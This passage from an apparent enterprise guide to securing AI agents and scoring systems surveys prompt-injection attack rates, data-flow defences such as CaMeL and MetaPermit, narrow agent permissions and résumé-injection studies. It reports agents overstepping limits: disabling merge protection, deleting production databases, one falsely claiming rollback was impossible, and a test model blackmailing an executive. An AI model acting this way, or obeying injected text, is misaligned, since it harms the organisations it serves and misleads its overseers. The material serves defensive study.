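| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, May 2026: web browsing, no extra safeguards | 31.5% |
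| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August 2026: instructions hidden in content an agent reads | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI, May 2026: mixed indirect attacks | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 29.6% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the model's system card and apply to the model with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the last two rows come from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a public leaderboard. Rates from different tests cannot be used to rank the models, because each test used its own attacks and tools.

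Newer models have generally done better. Sonnet 4.6 failed to resist 50.7% of the browser attacks that Opus 4.8 faced without safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November, so every model in the table is at least one generation old. A buyer should ask for figures on the exact version it will use.

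It should also ask for them by type of input, because an average can hide large differences, as LivePI's separate scores show. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, attacks by e-mail succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 20% against GPT-5.3-Codex. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, attacks through group chat succeeded every time against all five models tested. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but a company whose assistant reads group chats should give that result more weight than Opus 4.6's average of 10.7%. The good scores also come from small samples. A 2% rate in 50 attempts is one success, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

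On a fair comparison, a lower attack success rate means a model is harder to manipulate. Attackers also have to make more attempts, which gives the defender more chances to notice them. But the rate alone is not the probability of a breach, which also depends on how many people attack, how well they adapt and what the assistant can do once fooled. At Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5%, 500 independent attempts would still have a 92% chance of at least one success.

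### Designs that limit where data can go

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text, and to build the surrounding software so that the data still cannot leave. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, which splits the work between two LLMs and an ordinary program.

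Suppose an employee writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting."

1. A planning model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the meeting notes, find Bob's address and the name of the document, fetch the document, send it to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The planning model never sees the notes or the document, so text inside them cannot change the plan.
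3. When a line calls for understanding language, such as finding the address in the notes, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set form, here an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits the restrictions of all of them.
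5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a written policy. If the document's permitted readers include the address, the message goes out. If they don't, the interpreter stops or asks the employee.

Now suppose somebody hides an instruction in the meeting notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan is unchanged, but it would now send the document to the attacker. The check in step 5 prevents this, however the instruction is worded, because the attacker is not a permitted reader. Separating the two models would not prevent it on its own.

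CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injection attacks, with its security guarantee in force. A similar system without the defence completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so better engineering has narrowed the gap. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers charge for.

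This design works worst when the assistant has to read something before it can plan what to do. For example, it cannot carry out "Do whatever my manager's e-mail asks", because the planning model is not allowed to read the e-mail. Unfortunately, many people want an agent for tasks much like this.

Microsoft's FIDES takes a more flexible approach. It labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. The planner can keep untrusted text in a variable without reading it, as CaMeL does, or it can read the text. If it reads the text, its conversation becomes untrusted, and from then on the policy can block it from using any tool that might do damage. An agent could therefore read the manager's e-mail and draft a reply, but could not make a payment the e-mail asked for.

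*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. This is harder because such agents normally choose each click based on what they have just seen. In the paper's design, the planner writes out every branch of the task in advance. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add new steps, but could alter what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong planned branch. The defence guarantees only that the agent stays within its plan, which may include a harmful branch that was never expected to be used.

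A similar gap would matter for Copilot. If someone rebuilt it along CaMeL's lines, the interpreter would stop EchoLeak only if the policy counted displaying an image as sending data. A policy that covered e-mail and file sharing but treated the chat window as safe would have let the secret out. So these designs also depend on somebody having correctly listed the ways data can leave. They are still a considerable improvement on a filter, because programmers can find a route missing from the list and close it for good, while attackers can rephrase an instruction endlessly. Neither CaMeL nor FIDES guarantees that an answer is true, and hostile text can still distort a summary even when no data leaks.

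### Testing an assistant the company has bought

A company that builds its own assistant can adopt a data-flow design, and should if the assistant reads both outside mail and valuable secrets. A company that buys one is limited to the settings the supplier offers. It can switch off features that nobody needs, starting with web access from code and the display of outside images, and it can stop the assistant from reading outside mail for the few staff who handle the most sensitive documents. It should also keep on the supplier's filter, which stops crude attempts.

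The exits can be tested without an attack of any kind.

1. Set up an account that contains only invented documents, and a web server that the company controls.
2. Openly ask the assistant to show an image from that server with a word from one of the documents in its address. Then ask for a link, a saved file that contains the link, and a piece of code that contacts the server.
3. Look at the server's own log. A request containing the word means that the exit is open. The company's firewall log is no substitute, because the supplier's computers may have made the request.
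4. Visit the server from an ordinary browser as well, to confirm that it records requests at all. Without this, an empty log could just mean a broken server.
5. Repeat the test whenever the supplier adds a feature.

Some companies will want working links, so an open exit is not always a fault, but someone should have decided to leave it open. An empty log rules out only the forms that the tester tried. In early 2025, Copilot would have passed a test that used only ordinary links and images, even though the less common notation would still have let data out.

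## Giving agents their own identities and narrow permissions

An agent can do serious damage without leaking anything, for example by paying the wrong supplier or deleting a database. Blocking data leaks does nothing to prevent this. The damage depends on the access the agent has when it goes wrong, so the organisation has to decide whose access the agent uses and how much of it each task gets.

### Three ways to give an agent access

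The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a key that other programs already use. Database permissions usually belong to a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that such an account does not distinguish a human caller from a script or an LLM. If the agent misuses the key, the log shows only which account was used.

Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, commonly use the developer's own login. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) explains that such an agent can open every file the developer can, often including the keys to the live system. This access was reasonable when only the developer used it, but an agent also reads text that strangers wrote.

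Heaton describes how Adversa AI, a security vendor, tested GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI. The researchers ran the agent in a mode that carries out steps without asking and had it read a web page with hidden instructions. The project's production passwords and keys reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. One model carried out the attack in half the attempts and two others refused, but on the automatic setting the developer does not see which model is running. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability.

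Letting an agent use the developer's login also makes it hard to tell from the logs which of them ran a command. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust, a security vendor, counted about 1.28 million commands requested by coding agents on its customers' machines over four weeks, in response to roughly 132,000 prompts. That is nearly ten commands per prompt, and security tools attribute most of them to the user.

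An organisation can instead give each agent its own identity and have it act for a named user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want every agent to have unique keys or certificates.

| | Shared key | User's full login | Own identity, acting for a named user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the key opens for any program | Everything the user can open | What the agent and the user are both allowed, reduced to the task |
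| What the log shows | The shared account | The user | The agent, the user and the task |
| What a thief gains | Access until someone changes the key | All of the user's access | One resource, for a few minutes |
| What revoking it stops | Every program that uses the key | The user's own work as well | One agent or one task |
| Work to set up | Very little | None | Changes to the login system and often to each resource |

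The extra work is worth it for agents that move money, change records or read confidential files. For an agent that only looks up public exchange rates, its own key restricted to those lookups is enough.

### From a request to an expired token

Suppose Marta, a clerk who may approve payments of up to €1,000, asks an invoice agent to pay invoice 4471, for €840. In the design OpenAI recommends, the payment would go roughly like this.

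1. Verify the agent. The login system confirms that the caller is the registered invoice agent, running on an approved machine. The five countries' agencies also want the agent to prove cryptographically that its code is the expected, unmodified version.
2. Bind the task to the person. Marta has signed in herself, so the login system issues a task token that names her, the agent and the purpose, which is to pay invoice 4471. This token does not open the accounting system.
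3. Exchange it for access. A credential broker, a trusted service that issues tokens, swaps the task token for an access token. The new token works only at the accounting system, for one payment of €840, and only for five minutes. The software around the model holds the token and keeps it out of the model's input, so hostile text cannot persuade the model to reveal it.
4. Check the action at the resource. The accounting system confirms that the token is genuine, that the agent may make payments, that Marta may approve €840 and that invoice 4471 is still unpaid.
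5. Expire the token. It stops working after the payment or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

A request from Marta for €20,000 would fail at step 4. The token's short life matters because a broker can stop issuing tokens immediately, but those it has already issued may keep working until they expire.

Many invoices arrive without anyone asking the agent to pay them. In these cases, the task token can name the system that started the work. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) suggests giving agents without a human role their own service identity, with its own upper limit on permissions. The agent's owner in the inventory is then accountable for that standing authority.

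An agent may also pass part of a job to another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every handover to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges.

All this depends on what the resource can check. An old accounting package that accepts a single password cannot apply Marta's limit. A gateway in front of the package can apply it instead, provided there is no other route to the package. Standards are also unfinished, and the draft OpenAI cites on how agents should prove their identity and authority is not yet an internet standard. The five steps also do not show that invoice 4471 is legitimate.

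### Caps on speed and spending

Suppose an invoice agent, smaller than the one in the inventory and again with invented limits, is allowed to make 300 payments an hour of at most €2,000 each. Together these limits allow it to pay out €600,000 an hour, or €4.8 million in an eight-hour day, even though each limit looks modest by itself.

A €20,000 cap on total daily payments limits the loss. At full speed the agent makes a payment every 12 seconds, so ten payments of €2,000 would use up the cap in about two minutes, and the accounting system would reject the eleventh.

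The accounting system has to keep the running total, because if each access token carried its own €20,000 allowance, the agent would get a new allowance with every task. If the cap reset at midnight, €40,000 could leave in about four minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this.

Even with the cap, a loss of €20,000 a day that nobody notices for 30 days comes to €600,000, as much as the company could lose in one hour without the cap. Somebody therefore still has to review the payments.

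Caps also delay legitimate work. If month-end invoices come to €31,000, €11,000 has to wait for a person to handle it. OpenAI prefers temporary increases to permanent ones, which here would mean raising the cap for that day only.

Amount limits also don't define what the agent is entitled to buy. In OpenAI's example of an agent trying to renew a document-signing subscription, the supplier and the sum are both permitted. Suppose the subscription costs €450 a month and the renewal runs for 36 months (invented figures). The first payment is well under the €2,000 limit and uses little of the daily cap, but the renewal commits the company to €16,200. Lowering the limits would not solve this, because an agent that isn't authorised to sign contracts isn't authorised to sign even a €5 one.

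OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the renewal. The employee recognises a new commitment and asks someone. Conventional software stops because the renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and go ahead. The company can restore the reliability of conventional software by making the accounting system require the number of an invoice that someone else has approved. Marta's token for invoice 4471 would then not work for a renewal. The agent should also have no login that lets it accept new terms on the supplier's website.

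### Damage without an attacker

Nobody attacks the agent in the renewal example, which may be usual. Pluto Security, which sells security for AI tools, rated 74,037 findings from AI conversations in September and October 2026 as medium risk or higher. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 55% of these findings were tool misuse, meaning that an agent endangered data or systems through tools it had permission to use. Under 1% were attacks in which a prompt injection took over the agent's goal.

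These are shares of alerts, not of harmful incidents. Pluto rates alerts automatically, and its researchers describe even critical ones as pattern matches that they have not confirmed as attacks. The split also depends on the software recognising injections. If it missed the hostile text, it could have filed the result under tool misuse, since it would detect only a permitted tool doing something risky.

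Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, based on an OWASP report, gives nearly the opposite ranking. Both rankings could be right if agents often take small risks unprompted while attackers cause most of the failures that people count as security failures. The ranking matters less than it seems when setting permissions because, as Help Net Security points out, an attacker would exploit the same permissions that allow an unprovoked failure.

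In one of Pluto's conversation logs, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned the protection off, merged the change and turned the protection back on. It could do this because it had permission to change the protection settings. A merge does not require that permission, so the fix is to remove it.

The deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026 did far more damage. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that a coding agent found a Railway access token stored on the user's machine and used it to send a single command to delete the data. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for a person or a script.

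PocketOS's founder wrote that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and had not known it could delete stored data. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. It also kept the backups in the same storage volume, so they were deleted too, and the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway later restored the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway had already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it extended the delay to commands like this one.

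Limiting the token to domains would have stopped the agent, and so would running the agent on a machine where it could not find the token. Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped it, because it used a token that somebody had left within its reach. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible.

Telling an agent not to change data is no substitute for narrow permissions. In 2025 a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, and the count doesn't show how many agents worked without trouble.

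Some developers give agents the permissions that make such accidents possible. TechIntelPro's *UpGuard* (2026) describes a study in which UpGuard, a security vendor, examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files that developers had published on GitHub. In 20% of them, the agent could delete files without restriction. Public files include hobby projects, so the share inside companies may differ.

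### Fixed roles, permissions per task and rules over attributes

Least privilege requires a person or program to decide what access a task needs. With a fixed role, an administrator decides once, and the agent has the same permissions for every task. Anyone can read the list of permissions, and ordinary software enforces it the same way each time. This suits an invoice agent, whose tasks are all alike, but is a poor fit for a general office agent. Noyan gives the example of an engineering agent that has the same access when it summarises a project's introductory notes as when it repairs a live system.

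Noyan proposes dynamic capability scoping, which reduces the role's permissions for each task. The agent gets a permission only if it passes three checks:

- the role allows it;
- a classifier, separate from the agent, reads the user's request and predicts that the task needs it, with a higher bar for riskier permissions;
- it does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the customer database and sending e-mail outside the company.

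Even if hostile text misleads the classifier, the agent gets no permissions beyond its role and no forbidden combination of permissions. Nobody has yet tested the whole design, though. Noyan has so far produced data for a test, consisting of 600 synthetic requests at a fictional software company with six departments. An LLM labelled each request with which of 15 permissions it needs.

A single reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests, making 688 separate decisions. Agreement with the LLM, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.917. Kappa discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two labellers always agree. It rose to 0.967 after the reviewer re-examined the disagreements and attributed half of them to human error, but the same person had made the labels and judged the disputes. Before the re-examination, the LLM and the reviewer had chosen exactly the same permissions for only 68%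 of the requests, so deciding what a task needs is hard even without an attacker.

As a by-product, Noyan found 46 cases in which a plausible request needed a permission that the department's role lacked. The finance role, for instance, had no access to the issue tracker. After Noyan widened some roles, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, 3 cases remained. This is the most useful result for a company with fixed roles, which can run a similar check by comparing a month of real requests with a proposed role before enforcing it.

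Dynamic capability scoping works poorly when a task's needs grow midway. An agent investigating an alert may at first need only the ticket, then need to read the source code, and then need to run it to reproduce the fault. Because the classifier uses only the opening request, it either blocks the later work or grants too much access at the start. Noyan suggests an observe-only mode, which records what the system would have blocked to show what enforcement would break. The agent keeps its full role in this mode, so the mode adds no protection.

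Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, check each action instead of each task. Before the agent uses a tool, an LLM answers five questions by choosing from fixed lists of answers:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the user's request justify the details, such as the recipient?

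The answers are the inferred attributes, and a fixed list of rules turns them into a decision. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and an attacker, Eve, has planted a request for the money in the transaction history. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the LLM should answer that Alice's request does not justify this recipient. The rules then block the payment and return the reason to the agent, so it can try again with Bob.

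Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 simulated attacks on each of two models. They compared MetaPermit with CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, and with IPIGuard, which fixes the permitted sequences of tools before the agent reads any outside content.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks that succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed |
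|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 62.4% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |

Ma and colleagues examined the six cases that make up the 0.1% and found that the model had only mentioned the attack in its reasoning and rejected it, so no harmful action took place. They ran the rival defences themselves, so the comparison calls for some caution. CaMeL's totals are low partly because it completed none of the open-ended tasks.

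With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit also cut the completion rate from 45% to 9% on the shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on the GitHub tasks, a loss that staff would not tolerate for long.

Its decisions also vary when the same query is repeated. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 queries 20 times each, with identical wording. Only 42% of the queries got the same verdict every time, compared with 32% when an LLM simply answered "allow" or "deny". The rules are fixed, but they use five answers from an LLM, and all five stayed the same for just 6% of the queries. An auditor can see which answer led to a refusal, which is useful, but can't rely on the same query being refused again.

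In a tougher test, the researchers gave MetaPermit 95 malicious actions, along with text that revealed its rules and told the LLM which answers to give. MetaPermit allowed none of the actions, but with 95 attempts, the true rate at which it allows such actions could plausibly be as high as 3%.

MetaPermit also assumes that the user's request is legitimate. It compares an action with the request but does not check whether the user had the authority to make it. If Marta asked for a payment of €20,000, the payment would match her request even if it exceeded her limit, so the accounting system still has to check that limit.

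On this evidence, a company should start with fixed roles and add forbidden combinations, which ordinary software can enforce. Dynamic capability scoping is worth running in observe-only mode for agents whose work varies. MetaPermit could be an extra check on a few risky tools, where a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong payment.

### Approval points and approval fatigue

Sometimes the company does want the subscription renewed, and then a person has to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must determine which actions require approval. The agent that switched off the merge protection illustrates the risk of leaving that choice to an agent.

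Asking for approval of every command does not work either. People who face a stream of requests start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives 40 instructions a day and spends five seconds approving each command. At BeyondTrust's rate of nearly ten commands per prompt, the developer would have about 390 commands to approve, which would take about 32 minutes. Many developers would rather turn the requests off.

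In 94% of organisations with heavy agent use (1,000 or more sessions a month that report a permission setting), Pluto found at least one session with permission requests switched off. Zorz notes that this is a share of organisations, not of users. It does show that few of these organisations prevent staff from turning the requests off.

The invoice agent needs far fewer approvals if the accounting system handles the routine checks. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a day, and a person has to approve only new suppliers, changed bank details, new contracts and payments over the cap. That might come to three requests a day, few enough for the person to read each one properly.

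OpenAI recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. "Pay €1,900 to a supplier added yesterday, with no purchase order" is therefore a better request than "The invoice agent wants to use the payment tool", which gives the approver almost no information. The accounting system should write this text from the payment itself, because a manipulated agent could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The approval should cover only that payment, so that any change to the amount or the account requires a new approval.

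The company can test whether approvers read requests by occasionally inserting one they should refuse. If they approve it, or if the log contains long runs of approvals two seconds apart, the approval point has stopped working.

Pluto proposes restraining agents another way, by giving each one the organisation's values in plain language. It describes a coding agent that declined to loosen a merge rule and referred the developer to the security team, but it has published no statistics. Zorz discusses this alongside a deliberately artificial Anthropic test in which an older model, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules cut the rate to 37%. Written values may therefore lead agents to attempt fewer harmful actions, but a company still needs enforced limits for the rest.

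### Isolating the machine the agent runs on

Narrow tokens are of little use if the agent can also find broader ones, as one did at PocketOS. Isolation means running the agent in an enclosed environment that holds only the files for its task and can contact only approved addresses. OpenAI warns that the harness around the model does not provide this isolation by itself.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* reports that Reco, a security vendor, analysed 500 MCP servers, which connect agents to data and tools, and found that half could run operating-system commands directly. If hostile text tricks an agent connected to one of these servers, the attacker may be able to run commands on the machine with whatever access the agent has there.

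Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* scored the risk of 100 agents. Sandboxing cut the remaining risk score by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a container or in the cloud cut it by a factor of about 6, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The scores come from the vendor's own formula, which gives credit for isolation, so they do not measure how many breaches isolation prevents.

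For a coding agent, a reasonable arrangement has four parts:

- a new container for each task, with a copy of the one project and none of the developer's other files, which the company deletes afterwards;
- outgoing connections only to listed addresses;
- a credential broker outside the container, so that no long-lived keys are inside it;
- logs in a place where the agent cannot write, as the five countries' agencies recommend.

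Someone should then test the container from inside by trying to open a file elsewhere on the machine, contact an unlisted website, alter a log entry and find a key. All four attempts should fail. Reading the settings is not enough, since Microsoft had documented a network block for Copilot's code sandbox that did not work.

The list of addresses causes the most complaints, because developers constantly download packages of other people's code. An internal store of approved packages meets most of that need. Developers also need a quick way to request missing packages, or they will go back to running the agent on their own laptops.

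Isolating an agent does not limit what it can do through the services it is allowed to use, so the loss from a bad payment still depends on the checks and caps in the accounting system.

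## Protecting hiring and other scoring systems from manipulated input

A decision engine returns a score, and the harm comes when a recruiter or another program acts on it. The engine usually has no payment tool to cap or mailbox to restrict. An organisation also cannot keep outsiders' text away from it, because its purpose is to assess what outsiders submit. Fixing faults like those at McHire, where strangers could open applicants' records, does not stop an applicant from manipulating the score through their own application.

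### Where someone can corrupt a score

| Point of attack | Hiring | Credit or fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The application | An applicant hides extra keywords in a résumé | A borrower overstates their income |
| The prompt or model | A recruiter without the authority tells the model to waive a required qualification | Someone rewords a loan-underwriting prompt so that it disadvantages one group |
| The pass threshold | The company switches to another model and keeps the old cut-off | An insider raises the score at which a payment triggers a fraud check |
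| Past outcomes used for retraining | Applicants who cheated their way to an interview become examples of good candidates | Fraudsters make small payments that nobody disputes, so the next version treats the pattern as safe |

Applicants control only part of the data in a credit application, but misstating that part can make a scoring model miss more defaulters. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, using nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. They altered only fields that a borrower might misstate, such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. On unaltered data, a logistic regression, the simplest of their three models, identified 76% of the borrowers who defaulted. Under three attacks designed to disguise defaulters, it identified between 56% and 65%. These results are closer to a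 worst case than to what a lender should expect, because the attacks used full knowledge of the model, which few borrowers have, and a lender can check several of the altered fields against a credit report.

Training the same model on a mixture of altered examples brought the share back to 76% or more under those attacks, and lowered it by about one percentage point on honest data. Some of that gain came from the model learning to recognise changes of a fixed size. A borrower who lied by a different amount might still get through, so checking income against payslips is more dependable.

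A harmful change to a prompt can look prudent. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an attacking LLM repeatedly rewords a loan-underwriting prompt and keeps the versions that most favour White applicants over Black ones. One starting version tells the model to be more cautious about files that differ from those of the lender's best past borrowers. A manager could easily approve that sentence, so reviewers should see a prompt change's effect on past applications as well as its text.

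Threshold changes are harder to notice from individual cases. Suppose a bank holds payments with a fraud score above 70 so that staff can check them. Raising the threshold to 80 lets payments scoring between 70 and 80 through without that check, and each payment's record looks normal.

Corrupted training outcomes take the longest to notice, and the damage depends on what the company counts as success. If it retrains a hiring engine on who reached an interview, every manipulated résumé that succeeded makes the next version more likely to score similar résumés highly. Retraining on job performance a year later gives the company a chance to correct the error, but it still won't learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

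### Hidden text in real résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The study's detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%, for prompt injection. The rate was similar in two separate collections, one covering 17 months and the other six and a half years.

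The study's detailed figures show a peak followed by a fall, although according to its summary the practice has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the longer collection, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter collection, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés in that collection's source still grew because the volume of applications increased.

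More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss most manipulated résumés. Applicants had mostly hidden lists of skills, and some had pasted in the employer's own job requirements. People were already doing this in 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were manipulated. Two detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés. The third caught 87%, but more than 99% of its alarms were false.

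The paper's own two detectors check for a mismatch between the page a person sees and the text a computer extracts from it. The cheaper one flags PDF text that is smaller than 4 points, close in colour to its background, or almost invisible once the page is drawn. An LLM then reads only the flagged excerpts, which appear in about 2% of résumés, and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. The more expensive detector uses a vision model to compare pictures of the pages with the full extracted text and identify any text missing from the pictures.

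The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

False alarms came from decorative text, fragments left by file-conversion tools, and unusual headers. The vision model also sometimes misclassified visible text as hidden.

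The true share could be well above 1%, despite the result in the last row. Finding nothing in 100 résumés is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean about 1,800 missed cases, compared with roughly 720 that the detectors correctly found. The comparison also left out a quarter of the collection, mainly because the vision detector timed out on long documents.

Neither detector can catch a lie written in visible text. The study also did not measure whether the hidden text changed anyone's result, which would require an experiment.

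### What manipulation does to a score

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. Models labelled each candidate a strong match, a potential match or no match. The researchers then added one of four attacks to the profile: a direct command, hidden keywords, hidden work experience, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. They tried each attack in four positions and counted it as successful if the label improved.

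Hidden keywords, the most common trick in real résumés, were the weakest attack on most models, and the false notices were usually the strongest. Against GPT-4o Mini, hidden keywords succeeded 6.6% of the time and false notices 97.5%. About 95% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on its minimal reasoning setting and about 20% on its high setting, so a company that turns reasoning down to save money should retest its decision engine. All these models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

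Mu and colleagues then tested two defences: a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat, and extra training to recognise instructions that do not belong in the text. The overall success rates below are averages of their results for the four attack types.

| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | False notices that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
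| None | 42.2% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 32.1% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

With both defences on, the model also rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. Some may not have deserved their place, since résumé screening is subjective. Three people with hiring experience all agreed on only 25 of 61 pairs, even when the choice was simply match or no match. But a warning about cheating should not change the result of someone who has not cheated. Buyers need suppliers to report how defences affect honest candidates as well as how far they reduce successful attacks.

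How much an applicant gains by cheating also depends on how many others cheat. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a résumé, either praising the candidate or telling the model to rank the candidate first. When all ten candidates were equally experienced and only one cheated, the praise raised that candidate by 4.2 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places on GPT-4o-mini. The command raised the candidate by 4.1 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 on GPT-4o-mini.

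As more candidates added the sentence, the gain shrank, and on DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of the pool had done so. Widespread cheating can still harm honest applicants. The study did not measure this effect, but if nine of ten equal candidates cheat and the honest one drops from an average rank of 5.5 to last, the honest candidate loses 4.5 places while the others gain an average of only half a place each. At the rate in the hireEZ data, most small pools would contain one cheat or none, and a cheat gains most when no one else in the pool cheats.

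Baxi and colleagues also tested a mix of five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years'. On DeepSeek, the command raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average. They warn that the distortion matters most near the cut-off, although their experiment did not include one. A gain changes the outcome only if it moves a candidate above the cut-off. If the top three get interviews, a candidate who moves from seventh to third takes somebody else's interview, but one who moves from tenth to sixth still doesn't get one.

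The most recent of these experiments, in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), covers insiders as well as applicants. It tested four open-weight models on 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India. When a user without authority asked the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, they complied 65% of the time. Adding rules about who may change what reduced compliance to 6%. Replacing the spaces in the user's words with a special character, to mark them as a request, reduced it to about 1%. Having ordinary software check who may waive a requirement would be safer still.

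Commands inside the résumés worked up to about 96% of the time without protection. Warnings and marking could bring this below 6%, but one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept following the commands even when the text was marked. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested a simulated screener programmed to ignore any instruction inside a labelled data block. Placing applicants' text in the block was enough on its own to stop every attack, whereas filters without the block let 16.7% through. Barach acknowledges that the perfect score follows from how the screener was programmed and expects real models to do worse, which is consistent with the Nemotron-3-Ultra result.

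Roy and colleagues also found problems unrelated to attacks. When models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger one much more often if it came second. MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé, but still shortlisted it every time.

Scoring engines outside hiring have the same weakness. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an inserted command raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the grading prompt had no protection.

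### Why most flagged applicants may be innocent

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of their résumés contain injected text. A detector catches 95% of those résumés and wrongly flags 2% of the rest (both rates are invented).

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Share of flagged people who did nothing wrong: 198 ÷ 293, or about 68%

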